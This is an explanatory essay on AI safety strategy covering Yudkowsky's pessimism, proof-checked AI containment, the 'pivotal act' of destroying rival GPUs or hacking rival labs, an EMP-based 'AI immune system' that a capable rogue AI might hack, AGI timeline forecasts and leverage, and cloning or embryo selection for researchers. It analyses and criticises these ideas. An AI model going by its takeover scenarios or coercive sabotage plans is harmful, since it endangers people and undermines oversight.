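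If Yudkowsky is right, models that relate risk to the number of researchers have the wrong form, because a rare recruit adds a great deal while the average one adds almost nothing. He thought that more money for alignment mostly produced more low-quality work, because people chose projects that were sure to yield a publishable paper. But he said that something might go right with ten more people like Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose ideas he considered wrong but fundamental. A guest objected that people solve big problems by solving many small ones. Yudkowsky suspected that the guest expected AGI to arrive later, which would leave decades for the small solutions to accumulate.

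The most detailed proposal came from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who let MIRI use his name. He wanted people to run an AI system only if they had a mathematical proof that its behaviour would stay within safe limits, and he wanted hardware eventually to check the proof before running the program. Checking a proof takes little computation. He noted that a 500-line program can rapidly verify the 38,000 theorems in Metamath, a library of formal mathematics, and that an early AI system could already prove 56 per cent of them. To keep a robot butler on its owner's property, engineers would formally describe the robot, its program and the property's boundaries, and then prove that the robot never crosses those boundaries.

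Yudkowsky asked what the theorem would prove. A modern AI system consists largely of enormous lists of numbers that nobody can interpret. Mathematicians can prove that rounding errors in the calculations stay small, but he wasn't worried about those. The instruction "don't harm people" lacks the fairly clear formal meaning of "don't leave the house." Even a more readable kind of AI would have an inexact model of the world, so a proof about that model could fail in reality.

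AI systems have since become much better at proving theorems than the one in Omohundro's example. The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis supports his claim that people can rely on reasoning they could not have produced. It doesn't answer Yudkowsky's objection, because the Riemann Hypothesis was already stated exactly, and nobody has written an exact statement of safe behaviour for an AGI. Omohundro's method looks more promising for limited programs such as compilers and protein designers. He wanted to start with these and avoid AI agents that pursue goals freely until people knew how to constrain them.

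### The pivotal act

Yudkowsky judged nearly every proposal by whether it would stop the next group from building a dangerous AGI. In *AGI Ruin*, he makes this an explicit requirement. While only a few groups have AGI, one of them must use it for a "pivotal act", an action large enough to prevent anybody else from building an AGI that destroys the world. His example is to burn all GPUs, the chips on which most AI systems run. He says he does not advocate this, and offers it as a slight overestimate of how powerful a pivotal act must be. He also thinks that no weak, harmless AI could perform one, so somebody would first have to align a capable AGI, and in his view nobody knows how. The pivotal act therefore serves mainly as a test for plans, and he thinks every existing plan fails it.

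The requirement assumes that safety has to come from one decisive step. A commenter on a related debate pointed out that it could also come gradually, with partly aligned AI systems making people slightly less likely to build misaligned ones, and each improvement making the next easier. Whether there is time for that depends on how quickly dangerous systems spread.

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued against the idea that the first company with AGI should shut down all the others by force. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously wanted this, for instance by hacking the other companies or sending tiny robots to destroy their chips. Critch accepts that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets other projects continue after one company has built a safe AGI, one of them will probably build an unsafe one. But he argues that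 the company doesn't have to stop them itself. Before it has AGI, it will probably develop other surprising capabilities, which it can demonstrate to influential outsiders who had not believed in them. Those outsiders can then help to regulate everyone.

Critch's other objection is that the intention does harm even if nobody carries it out. Rivals who learn that a company plans to destroy their equipment will fear for their safety and race to get AGI first. The company needs employees willing to take part in such a plan, and they will find it hard to trust outsiders or, as the team grows, one another. If the company does obtain a powerful system, its staff will feel pressure to use it before anyone can stop them. These harms begin when the company adopts the plan, while the benefit comes only if it builds AGI first, aligns it and succeeds in the attack. Critch thinks humanity should have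 the ability to destroy hardware in an emergency, but that AGI developers should not be the ones planning to build it.

Several commenters replied that supporters of a pivotal act were more pessimistic than Critch about persuading institutions such as the United Nations to act, and had not made a mistake in logic. One remarked that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan.

Critch's follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, tries to describe how many institutions could make the change together. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices uses electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. Separate states and companies would design, build and install the parts, so no single group would have to impose the system. Yudkowsky asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and what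 would happen to countries that refused. He thought the proposal sounded less frightening than burning GPUs only because it was vaguer. Another commenter noted that software able to recognise rogue AI would have to be complex, and a capable AI could probably hack it.

Yudkowsky's questions show that dividing the work does not remove the coercion. Critch still has an answer, because it matters who coerces. States already inspect nuclear plants and seize illegal weapons, and people tolerate this more readily than they would a company sabotaging its competitors.

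### Counting in log odds

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "Death with Dignity". The announcement was partly a joke, but its argument was serious. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, and that people should help it die with slightly more dignity, which he defined as humanity's log odds of survival. By this measure, someone who improves those odds has achieved something, even if everybody probably dies anyway. So he was not advising people to give up, though many readers thought he was.

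The log odds of an event with probability p are

ln(p / (1 − p)).

The log-odds of survival are ln(0.01 / 0.99) = −4.60 at a 1 per cent chance and −3.89 at 2 per cent, so moving from 1 to 2 per cent raises them by 0.70. The same one-point increase from 50 to 51 per cent raises them by only 0.04.

| Change in the chance of survival | Percentage points gained | Log odds gained |
|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 2%, for certain | 1 | 0.70 |
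| From 50% to 51%, for certain | 1 | 0.04 |
| From 1% to 11%, with a 10% chance of success | 1 (expected) | 0.25 (expected) |

Probability and log odds often rank actions the same way. Log odds rise whenever probability rises, so if two actions start from the same point and their effects are certain, the same one is better on both measures. For example, if the starting probability is 1 per cent, an action that raises it to 3 per cent is better on both measures than one that raises it to 2 per cent.

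With gambles, the measures can disagree. Suppose that a project has a 10 per cent chance of raising the probability of survival from 1 to 11 per cent, and otherwise changes nothing. The overall chance of survival is then

0.1 × 0.11 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.02,

exactly as if somebody had raised it to 2 per cent for certain. But the expected gain in log odds is only 0.1 × 2.50 = 0.25, about a third of what the certain improvement earns. Someone who cares only about whether humanity survives has no reason to prefer the certain improvement.

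Averaging log odds can even favour the worse option. A gamble that moves survival from 1 per cent to either 3.5 or 0.1 per cent, with equal probability, raises the overall chance to 1.8 per cent but lowers the average log odds by about 0.5, so anyone using this average would reject it. Starting from 99 per cent, they would accept an equal gamble between 96.5 and 99.9 per cent, which raises the average log odds by about 0.5 but lowers the overall chance to 98.2 per cent. Calculating the overall probability first and then converting it to log odds avoids both errors.

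Log odds are more useful for seeing how separate contributions combine. A 1 per cent chance corresponds to odds of 1 to 99, and seven successive doublings raise these to 128 to 99, or 56 per cent. The first doubling adds one percentage point and the seventh adds 17, although both add the same amount in log odds. Much of the value of early work may therefore depend on other people doing the rest. If nobody does, the first doubling still adds one point, which is 80 million expected lives in a population of 8 billion. A pessimist who can add a point can therefore justify the effort without using log odds.

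Pessimism lowers the return on work, however, if a given amount of work adds a fixed amount to the log odds of survival. Work that adds 0.04 raises the chance of survival from 50 to 51 per cent, but from 1 to only about 1.04 per cent, a gain 25 times smaller. Yudkowsky wrote that he had worked hardest when he thought the chances were about even, and had since allowed himself to slow down a little. This is consistent with the arithmetic, though nobody has shown that effort raises the log odds at a constant rate.

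*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts for the sake of argument that people should maximise log odds, but argues that Yudkowsky's language is depressing and likely to make them less effective. It suggests the language of card games instead, where outs are the cards left in the deck that would let a player win, and a losing player should prepare for one of them to turn up. This image is more encouraging, but nobody knows which lucky developments are possible with AGI, whereas a card player knows what is in the deck.

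### Whether despair justifies extreme acts

If nearly everyone is going to die anyway, almost any attempt to prevent it may seem worth making, and this reasoning has some mathematical basis. Suppose a desperate scheme saves humanity with probability q and removes any other chance of survival if it fails. It improves the chance of survival whenever q is greater than the present chance. If the present chance is 50 per cent, few schemes would qualify, but if it is 1 per cent, a scheme with a 2 per cent chance of success would.

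The difficulty is knowing that q is 2 per cent and not a tenth of that. Yudkowsky thinks people badly overestimate such schemes, because an untested plan in a complicated field meets many problems that its inventor didn't foresee. A plan that seems at first to have a 40 per cent chance has, in his view, practically none. He also warns against assuming away every fact that would make a plan hopeless. A plan that would work half the time if three convenient assumptions held, each with an independent probability of 20 per cent, succeeds with probability

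0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.004.

This is less than the 1 per cent chance it would put at risk.

One reader of the April post argued that people should break ordinary moral rules if doing so improved the chance of success by even one in 100,000, which would be worth 80,000 expected lives among people now alive. But nobody can measure such a small effect, and another reader pointed out that people often get even the direction wrong. The damage can be certain, because someone who lies or resorts to violence to reduce the risk from AI makes others less willing to believe or work with anyone who warns about it. Yudkowsky expects that any unforeseen opportunity will need that cooperation. He therefore advises people to keep to their ordinary ethics, and says he knows of no extreme unethical act that would save the world.

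His advice is in tension with the pivotal act, since burning the world's GPUs would be extreme. He can reply that he does not advocate it and that nobody is able to do it. But the restraint then depends partly on a factual judgement, and readers who believe they have found an exception may not feel bound by it. Critch's objection covers more cases, because the intention to carry out such an act would cause the fear and racing he describes even if the plan could work.

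None of this counts against long shots that do no harm when they fail. If the chance of survival is 1 per cent, an independent and harmless scheme with a 2 per cent chance of success raises it to almost 3 per cent. This argument supports cloning exceptional scientists, which somebody proposed in response to the 2021 discussion, only if that scheme is also independent and harmless.

### Pessimism that makes itself true

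In the preface to the 2021 transcript, which MIRI published, Yudkowsky passes on Critch's warning that if people think AGI developers can't coordinate, they won't try to, and the prediction will be self-fulfilling.

Suppose each of two companies will pause if it thinks the other is at least 60 per cent likely to pause, and will otherwise continue. If both put the chance at 70 per cent, they pause, but at 50 per cent they continue, and each can then say that it was right to be pessimistic. A respected forecaster who lowers both companies' estimates from 70 to 50 per cent therefore prevents the pause, even if nothing else about the companies or their technology has changed.

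Yudkowsky responded by narrowing his claim. He thought that some of the leading people at DeepMind and Anthropic would rather coordinate than destroy the world, and he urged anyone who felt the same to join whoever was ahead without being "too picky". Even if this delayed the end by only a year, he preferred that to nothing. He was pessimistic about what would happen once the technology had spread further. Simple arithmetic gives this pessimism some support, since if five more groups each have an independent 90 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all five do so is 59 per cent.

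Critch's warning applies to predictions about people. A company's decision to pause can depend directly on what it expects its rivals to do. Gloomy talk may also discourage researchers from attempting alignment, but it can't make the technical problem harder. Dario Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down while his own company was still racing, which suggests that at least one industry leader was willing to coordinate when a thorough pessimist might not have expected it.

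## How the expected date of AGI changes what is worth doing

Anyone choosing an intervention needs some idea of when AGI will arrive, because much of the work has to be finished before then. Forecasters' estimates differ by decades, and people who assign the same probabilities still disagree about which date to plan for.

### Current forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts when companies will have an "Automated Coder". This is an AI so good at programming that the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer*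 (2026). In August the group reported that its forecasts had moved slightly earlier again.

Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, collects forecasts of more demanding milestones. A post on the blog Multiplier gives another forecast, by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | mid-2028 |
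| Lifland | Automated Coder | mid-2030 |
| Kokotajlo | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 |
| Greenblatt | Full automation of AI research | March 2031 |
| Ord | AI that could take over the world if misaligned, and that doubles the rate of scientific progress | 2038 |
| Ege Erdil, co-founder of the research group Epoch AI | Full automation of remote work | 2045 |

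Part of the spread comes from forecasters using different milestones, since an AI that replaces every programmer might still be unable to run a company. But Kokotajlo, Erdil and Ajeya Cotra answered the same question in 2023, about replacing 99 per cent of fully remote jobs, and their medians were still far apart. Each forecaster is also very unsure. Kokotajlo thinks 2028 is the most likely year for AI that matches top experts, yet he gives only a 27 per cent chance that it will exist by then and a 10 per cent chance that it is more than 25 years away. Ord's 80 per cent interval runs from three years to a hundred. On Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, the average predicted time until AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 over five years.

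The AI Futures Project's preferred method extrapolates how much AI speeds up programming. If programmers work u times as fast with AI as without it, the group assumes that u − 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that u is now 2, that u − 1 doubles every five months, and that u will be 20 when the Automated Coder arrives. So u − 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

log₂(19) × 5 = 4.25 × 5 ≈ 21 months,

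or from August 2026 to about May 2028. The starting value is uncertain. A METR study found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considers too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.2 would delay the milestone by only a year, because exponential growth soon makes up the difference. The assumption that the doubling continues matters more.

Self-reported figures are much higher. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. If that were the true value of u, the milestone would be about four months away. But METR estimated that the company's pace of progress had only doubled, so either the employees overrate the help they get or something other than their own work limits progress.

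METR's assessment came out in November, after all these forecasts. thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation, in which Anthropic's research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of 2027. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that such extrapolations mislead because benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. He points to OpenAI's records of its own research work. From June to October 2026, the length of task that its AI completes 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly than the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's measurements would predict. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which has published less. METR's public case for acceleration relies heavily on benchmark scores, which have risen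 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Both findings could be correct if AI is improving quickly at well-specified tasks and slowly at messy ones, and AGI would have to do both kinds.

The AI Futures Project's August forecasts assume that companies develop AI as fast as technically feasible. This makes them a reasonable baseline for judging a proposal to slow development, but the dates they give may be too early.

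### Leverage in 2027, 2035 and 2045

The most probable date isn't always the best one to plan for. Suppose someone thinks AGI has a 20 per cent chance of arriving by 2028. Work aimed at that case would avert 5 microdooms if AGI arrived by then, while work aimed at a later arrival would avert 1 if it came later. Preparing for the early case is worth 0.2 × 5 = 1 microdoom in expectation, and preparing for the later one 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. They should prepare for the less likely case because their leverage, the good their effort does if a particular timeline turns out to be true, is five times higher there.

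People who recommend focusing on short timelines often say that work there has the most leverage, because few people are working on the problem yet and a takeover is more likely if AGI comes soon. William MacAskill and Mia Taylor argue in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) that this overlooks how much value preventing a takeover would save.

One analysis compares three dates for the full automation of AI research. If it happens by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies will very likely achieve it, and capabilities will probably then rise very fast, with no binding agreements on AI in place. If it happens in 2035, governments will have had years to get used to AI, progress after automation will probably be slower, and the leader might be Chinese. If it happens in 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead.

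Let p be the probability of avoiding an AI takeover, and v the value of the future if people avoid one, on a scale where a takeover scores 0 and the best achievable future scores 1. The expected value of the future is then p × v, and an intervention can raise it in two ways:

gain from preventing takeover = (increase in p) × v

gain from improving futures without takeover = p × (increase in v)

Alignment research is worth more when the future without an AI takeover would be more valuable (higher v), because a takeover would then destroy more. Work to prevent a coup is wasted if AI takes over anyway, so it is worth more when we are more likely to avoid a takeover (higher p).

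MacAskill and Taylor estimate v by asking what else could go wrong and multiplying four probabilities. For each one, they assume that there is no takeover and that the conditions above it hold. They define extreme concentration of power as fewer than 20 people controlling nearly all the world's resources.

| | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
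|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other major catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough power goes to people with good values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| These people reason well and can bargain with others | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Published value of v | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

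Taylor and MacAskill both find the future most valuable in the 2035 scenario, where it is worth about 30 per cent more than in the 2027 scenario on Taylor's figures and about 50 per cent more on MacAskill's. Lowering the risk of takeover by one percentage point in 2035 therefore does as much good as lowering it by 1.3 points in 2027 on Taylor's figures, or 1.5 points on MacAskill's. This comparison leaves out how likely each scenario is. If the 2027 scenario is one and a half times as probable as the 2035 one, the difference is cancelled on MacAskill's figures and more than cancelled on Taylor's.

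The result depends mostly on the least certain inputs. MacAskill and Taylor name concentration of power as the main reason the future is worth less on short timelines, but the first two rows of the table alone would make 2035 only 4 to 6 per cent better than 2027. The rest of the difference comes from the other two rows, people's values and how well they reason and bargain, although a less extreme concentration of power also lowers the estimate for values. Taylor calls her numbers for these two rows "illegible guesses", and MacAskill is particularly unsure about the last one. Taylor's 2045 column also seems to contain an error, since its four probabilities multiply to 0.16, not 0.14. Correcting it reduces the advantage of 2035 over 2045 on her figures from 93 to 75 per cent, but doesn't change the order of the dates.

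The assumption about China strongly affects the comparison with 2045. Taylor gives China a 10, 30 or 50 per cent chance of gaining a decisive advantage over every other country in the three scenarios, and expects this to produce extreme concentration of power about half the time. For the United States with the same advantage, she puts that risk at 22, 10 or 7 per cent. If the Chinese risk equalled the American one, her estimated chances of avoiding extreme concentration would be about 79, 92 and 94 per cent, and 2045 would be the best date on this measure instead of the worst. Nobody has observed either government with such an advantage, so the figures are hard to defend or refute. MacAskill mentions in China's favour that a state able to control information might protect people better from harmful ideas spread by AI.

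MacAskill and Taylor initially expected the future to be worth most on the longest timelines, and changed their minds partly because of China. The formula is more useful than the ranking of timelines, which they say could easily have favoured the shortest if they had used a slightly different model or done the same exercise on another day.

### Why researchers and funders get different advice

MacAskill and Taylor think that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start now may well pass the threshold of 1.5, and should focus on shorter timelines. If AGI comes soon, there will be little time to train recruits, so people who already understand the problem will be scarce, more so than money, because new projects cannot quickly absorb tens of billions of dollars.

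Funders gain more from waiting. MacAskill and Taylor estimate that effective altruism, a movement that has supplied much of the money and staff for AI safety, has grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year. Eight more years at those rates would multiply its resources by two to six. If progress after automation were slower, funders would also have longer to pay for human-level AI researchers that people could still control, running as many copies as they could afford. But they would face more competition from governments and other donors, who would have had time to act and might already have found the best opportunities. MacAskill and Taylor still advise funders to plan for dates nearer 2035.

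When they published this advice, the 2027 scenario was almost two years away. By the end of November 2026 it was 13 months away, so fewer projects could still finish in time. METR's findings had also made the scenario seem more likely. The shorter time lowers the value of preparing for the scenario and the higher probability raises it, but no one has estimated which effect is larger.

For people trying to improve futures without a takeover, MacAskill and Taylor tentatively recommend planning for dates around 2045. They expect p to be higher by then because more people will have worked on safety and because a slower transition would give weaker, trusted models more time to help control stronger ones. They also note that p could instead be lower, because today's models learn first from human writing, which may make them unusually easy to align, and an AGI built in 2045 might work quite differently.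 It is also unclear whether v will be easier to raise later. Researchers will understand more, but people worried about AI are close to today's leading companies and would have less influence over a government project or a Chinese company.

### Weighting the years

Multiplier proposes asking when people will make the most important decisions about AI, instead of when AI will reach some level of ability. Some may come well before full automation, and others afterwards, about how to use what people have built. Greenblatt gives a 25 per cent chance that AI research will be fully automated by September 2028, but he thinks the decisions made before 2029 account for only 15 per cent of the total importance, and those made after 2036 for 40 per cent.

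The post then multiplies each period's share of importance by the leverage of work aimed at it. Leverage is 3 before 2029 because the problem is more neglected now and people know which companies, methods and politicians to target. It is 1 from 2029 to 2036 and one third after that.

| Period | Share of importance | Leverage | Product | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 0.45 | 44% |
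| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 0.25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 0.20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 0.13 | 13% |

The post gives the example of a two-year master's degree in public policy that starts in January 2027. The degree makes each later year of work 40 per cent more useful through 2036 and has no effect after that. Assume the degree would take up all the time before 2029. On importance alone, skipping the degree scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 and taking it scores 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63. If work before 2029 also has three times the leverage, skipping it scores 3 × 15 + 45 = 90, so the student should start work at once.

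The leverage figures come from a survey that asked a slightly different question, and the post says they may be "totally wrong". In this example they could be very inaccurate without changing the answer, because skipping the degree is better whenever leverage before 2029 exceeds 1.2. The 40 per cent matters just as much, because if the degree doubled the student's usefulness, taking it would be exactly as good as starting at once.

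It isn't clear whether the 3 already accounts for the value of the future that a prevented takeover would save. If it doesn't, using MacAskill and Taylor's published values of v reduces the weight on the years before 2029 from 44 per cent to between 35 and 40 per cent, which is still more than any other period receives.

### The dispute over betting on short timelines

Ord thinks people should plan for a wide range of AGI dates instead of asking whether timelines are short or long. Experts disagree, and he sees little reason for anyone to be confident that their own view is correct. He compares an official who picks a convenient date from the range to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He thinks governments do too little to prepare for an early AGI, while people who already work on AI safety may do too little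 that would help if it comes late.

By 2035 there might be different leading companies, a stronger Chinese chip industry and mass unemployment, so a plan that is politically impossible now might work then. The community that warns about AI might also have lost credibility because AGI had not arrived when expected. Research fields, organisations and careers in government take years to build. Ord once thought there was no time left to write another book, since a book takes about five years to have an effect. But he sees only a one in five chance of transformative AI within five years, so the book keeps 80 per cent of its expected value. In Wiblin's *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded in July, Ord says that even a 50 per cent loss hardly matters if the slow project would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good as a quick one.

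Greenblatt's own distribution is fairly wide too, so a wide distribution doesn't by itself settle the matter. The two positions can be compared with a simple model. Let q be the probability that AGI arrives before a slow project has any effect. A quick project does one unit of good if AGI comes late and L units if it comes early. The slow project does B units if AGI comes late and nothing if it comes early. It is the better choice if

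B > 1 + qL / (1 − q).

| Probability that AGI comes first (q) | Required B if L = 1 | Required B if L = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 80% | 5 | 13 |

With Ord's q of 20 per cent, the book needs to do only 1.75 times as much good as the quick project, even if early leverage is 3. Greenblatt's median for full automation was about five years away, so q is roughly 50 per cent for a five-year project and the requirement rises to 4 times. Ord and Greenblatt could therefore both recommend a project that promised ten times as much good. Ord guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years should still choose it about half the time after allowing for AI. Embryo selection takes decades, so its q is much higher than a book's.

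The model gives a quick project no lasting benefits beyond its one unit, which may understate the project's value. Forethought points out that people who work on short timelines also build a research community that could turn to other problems if AGI is late. Researchers whose work is aimed at later dates have to guess what AGI will look like, which Multiplier counts as a further disadvantage of such work. A master's degree doesn't have that problem, because it remains useful whatever form AGI takes.

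The model also evaluates one project at a time. Ord wants different people to prepare for different AGI dates, so that each is covered. A person with a rare chance to reach high office in ten years should take it, and a researcher who can improve safety this year should carry on. He warns against choosing a plan to avoid feeling foolish later. Someone whose five-year project becomes obsolete after two years may regret it, even though it was the right choice given the evidence at the start.

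### Whether a good intervention depends on the date

Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, argues in *Enough about AI timelines* (2025) that most of this discussion is unnecessary. She thinks people have known for years that the danger is too great and too close, and that an intervention is probably weak if it needs revising after every new forecast. She campaigns for an indefinite pause in developing the most capable models, and would want one whether AGI was two years away or ten. She has seen people abandon projects that would have peaked in 2029 and spend months looking for faster ones, which turned out to be worse. They forget that a project can do good before it peaks, and that AGI may come later than the median forecast.

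The commenters who replied to her mostly accepted that people plan too much around a single year, but gave examples of decisions that do depend on the date. If the crucial choices come before January 2029, the current US administration will make them, and a campaign needs allies among Republicans. If they come later, Democrats may matter as much. The date also affects when donors should spend and whether officials will remember what campaigners told them. Todd agreed that nobody should change plans from month to month, but thought the large shortening of timelines between 2022 and 2024 was a good reason to reconsider plans.

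One commenter raised an argument by the researcher Carl Shulman that campaigning for a pause too early could make governments less willing to agree to one when it would matter most. Elmore answered that trying to time a campaign so precisely is too clever, and that a movement gains influence by asking early and often. If she is right, campaigners can make the same demand regardless of the forecasts, though a rough idea of the date would still help them decide which politicians to approach first and how quickly to spend their money.

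## Raising human intelligence: cloning, embryo selection and gene editing

In the 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky said that something might go right if the field had ten more people like Paul Christiano. That December, *Taking Clones Seriously* (2021) asked whether such people could be produced by cloning. The essay assumes that everything Yudkowsky said is true, in which case only an unlikely scientific breakthrough can prevent disaster. If AGI is still a few decades away, children cloned from exceptional scientists could grow up in time to attempt one. The essay suggests ten clones of Christiano, ten of the mathematician John von Neumann, and one or two of the physicist E. T. Jaynes.

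It stops short of recommending this. What it asks is that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, or somebody similar should find out what cloning a person would cost and how much difference it could make. Such a study could be worth paying for even if cloning looks like a bad idea, because the funder remains free to drop it. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a cloning programme would do 1,000 units of good, and a 95 per cent chance that it would do 100 units of harm. Starting the programme now has an expected value of

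0.05 × 1,000 − 0.95 × 100 = −45.

Now suppose that a study gives the right answer nine times in ten, and that the funder goes ahead only if the answer is favourable. Before costs, the study is worth

0.05 × 0.9 × 1,000 − 0.95 × 0.1 × 100 = 35.5.

One commenter thought that merely investigating would do enormous damage, because a scandal could discredit people who warn about AI. In this example, a scandal that did 40 units of damage would be enough to make the study a mistake. The essay concedes that the work might have to be secret, but secrecy would make a leak more damaging.

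### How good the clones would be

A clone is an identical twin born later. Exceptional people usually owe something to luck as well as to their genes. A clone inherits only the genes, so clones will on average be less exceptional than the originals.

A commenter on the essay tried to calculate how far clones of a highly intelligent person would fall short of the original in IQ. He assumed that the original was 5 standard deviations above the mean (a score of 175, which about one person in 3.5 million reaches) and that genes account for 80 per cent of the variation in IQ. He estimated that the clones would average 4.47 standard deviations above the mean, with a spread of 0.44, so about 12 per cent of them would match the original.

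His 4.47 is 5 × √0.8, but the factor should be 0.8. If genes explain 80 per cent of the variation and identical twins have nothing else relevant in common, the correlation between their IQs is 0.8. The clones' average is therefore 5 × 0.8 = 4.0, and their standard deviation is √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. To match the original, a clone has to be at least 1.67 of these standard deviations above the clones' average, and about 5 per cent will be.

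The square root applies instead to the relationship between a person's IQ and his own genes. Multiplying 5 by √0.8 gives the original's expected genetic endowment in genetic standard deviations. Each of those is worth only √0.8 standard deviations of IQ, so the expected IQ is found by multiplying by √0.8 again, which gives 4.0. The commenter's spread is also too small, because it covers the clones' own luck but not the uncertainty about how much of the original's score came from his genes. All clones of one person share those genes, so they would tend to succeed or disappoint together, and a programme would do better to clone several people.

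The heritability of 80 per cent is at the top of the range of estimates. Another commenter quotes 57 to 73 per cent from early studies of adult twins.

| Correlation between clone and original | Clones' average (standard deviations) | Spread | Share matching a +5 original | Clones needed for ten matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The commenter's calculation | 4.47 | 0.44 | 12% | 85 |
| 0.8 | 4.0 | 0.60 | 4.8% | 210 |
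| 0.7 | 3.5 | 0.71 | 1.8% | 560 |
| 0.6 | 3.0 | 0.80 | 0.6% | 1,600 |

Even 5 per cent is more than 150,000 times the rate in the general population, so the commenter was right that cloning would produce such people very efficiently. It may still be no better than ordinary reproduction. Someone else pointed out that the children of two exceptional donors vary more than clones do, which helps if the aim is to get a few extreme results. If IQ genes simply add up, the children of two +5 donors also average 4.0, but with a spread of about 0.82, and 11 per cent of them reach their parents' level. The reply was that nobody knows of a female von Neumann, and that a weaker partner lowers the average. On the same assumptions, though, the children do as well as clones if the partner is at about +4.1. About one person in 40,000 is at that level, and egg donation and surrogacy are already legal in many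 places.

The better argument for cloning is that the field needs achievement, and IQ is only a convenient measure of it. Great work seems to require persistence, curiosity and unusual interests as well as intelligence, perhaps all at once. Genes for personality appear to act in combination much more than genes for IQ do. Sexual reproduction breaks up these combinations, which may be why the children of geniuses are seldom geniuses. A clone inherits the combinations intact. The commenter who made this argument calls the heritability of achievement a puzzle, because too few eminent people have identical twins to measure it. He gave numbers only for IQ because only IQ has good data.

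### Objections to cloning

A clone of Christiano might not work on alignment. Commenters thought the clone would be more likely to be interested in AI or philanthropy in general than in the small overlap between them, and he might make AI more capable. The essay responds that these are reasons to estimate the chances before deciding.

Hiring is also quicker than cloning. One reader compared cloning with recruiting the top 100 contestants in the International Mathematical Olympiad each year for 20 years, and others suggested paying established researchers a million dollars a year to change fields. Cloning might produce a kind of person who doesn't yet exist, which hiring can't do, but the average clone wouldn't be such a person, since about 10,000 Americans should already be at or above +4 standard deviations.

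Nobody has cloned a human. The usual method moves the nucleus of a donor's cell into an egg. It needs an intact nucleus, which rules out cloning von Neumann, who died in 1957. In 2018, researchers in Shanghai reported the first two monkeys cloned this way, after implanting 79 embryos in 21 surrogates. At that rate, producing 210 children would require some 8,300 embryos and 2,200 women, most of whom would not have a baby. Many countries ban reproductive cloning. The United States has no federal ban, but several states have their own, and the Food and Drug Administration claims authority over it.

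Several commenters saw no ethical difference between raising a clone well and raising any other child well. Others thought that taking a dead man's genes might wrong him, and felt uneasy about an organisation creating children for a purpose. A child who knows she is Einstein's clone may feel like a failure if she doesn't revolutionise physics. One suggestion was to place clones with adoptive parents and tell nobody. But parents who didn't know their child was a clone might not ask the school to move the child ahead. Gifted children do better when they are moved ahead, and in an Australian study of 60 exceptionally gifted children, 33 never skipped a grade.

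### Embryo selection in 2026

Parents can already choose among embryos by predicted intelligence. In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces several embryos. A company reads their DNA and computes a polygenic score for each, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. Stein (2026) reports in *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* that Herasight screens embryos for disease risks and for traits including height and IQ. Its competitor Nucleus Genomics offers to screen for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and to predict intelligence, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing*.

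In September 2026 Nucleus announced a model that, by the company's own figures, gives an expected gap of 14.3 IQ points between the highest and lowest of ten embryos. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) explains that the relevant gain is half of this, about 7 points, because the alternative to the top embryo is an average one, not the worst. A 2019 study in *Cell* estimated the gain at only about 3 points.

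The figure of 7 follows from the score's accuracy. If siblings' IQs correlate at 0.5, they vary around the family average with a standard deviation of 10.6 points. Nucleus reports that its score explains 19 per cent of the variation between siblings, so the score's correlation with IQ within a family is √0.19 = 0.44, and the predicted IQs have a standard deviation of 0.44 × 10.6 = 4.6 points. The best of ten random draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and 1.54 × 4.6 is about 7.

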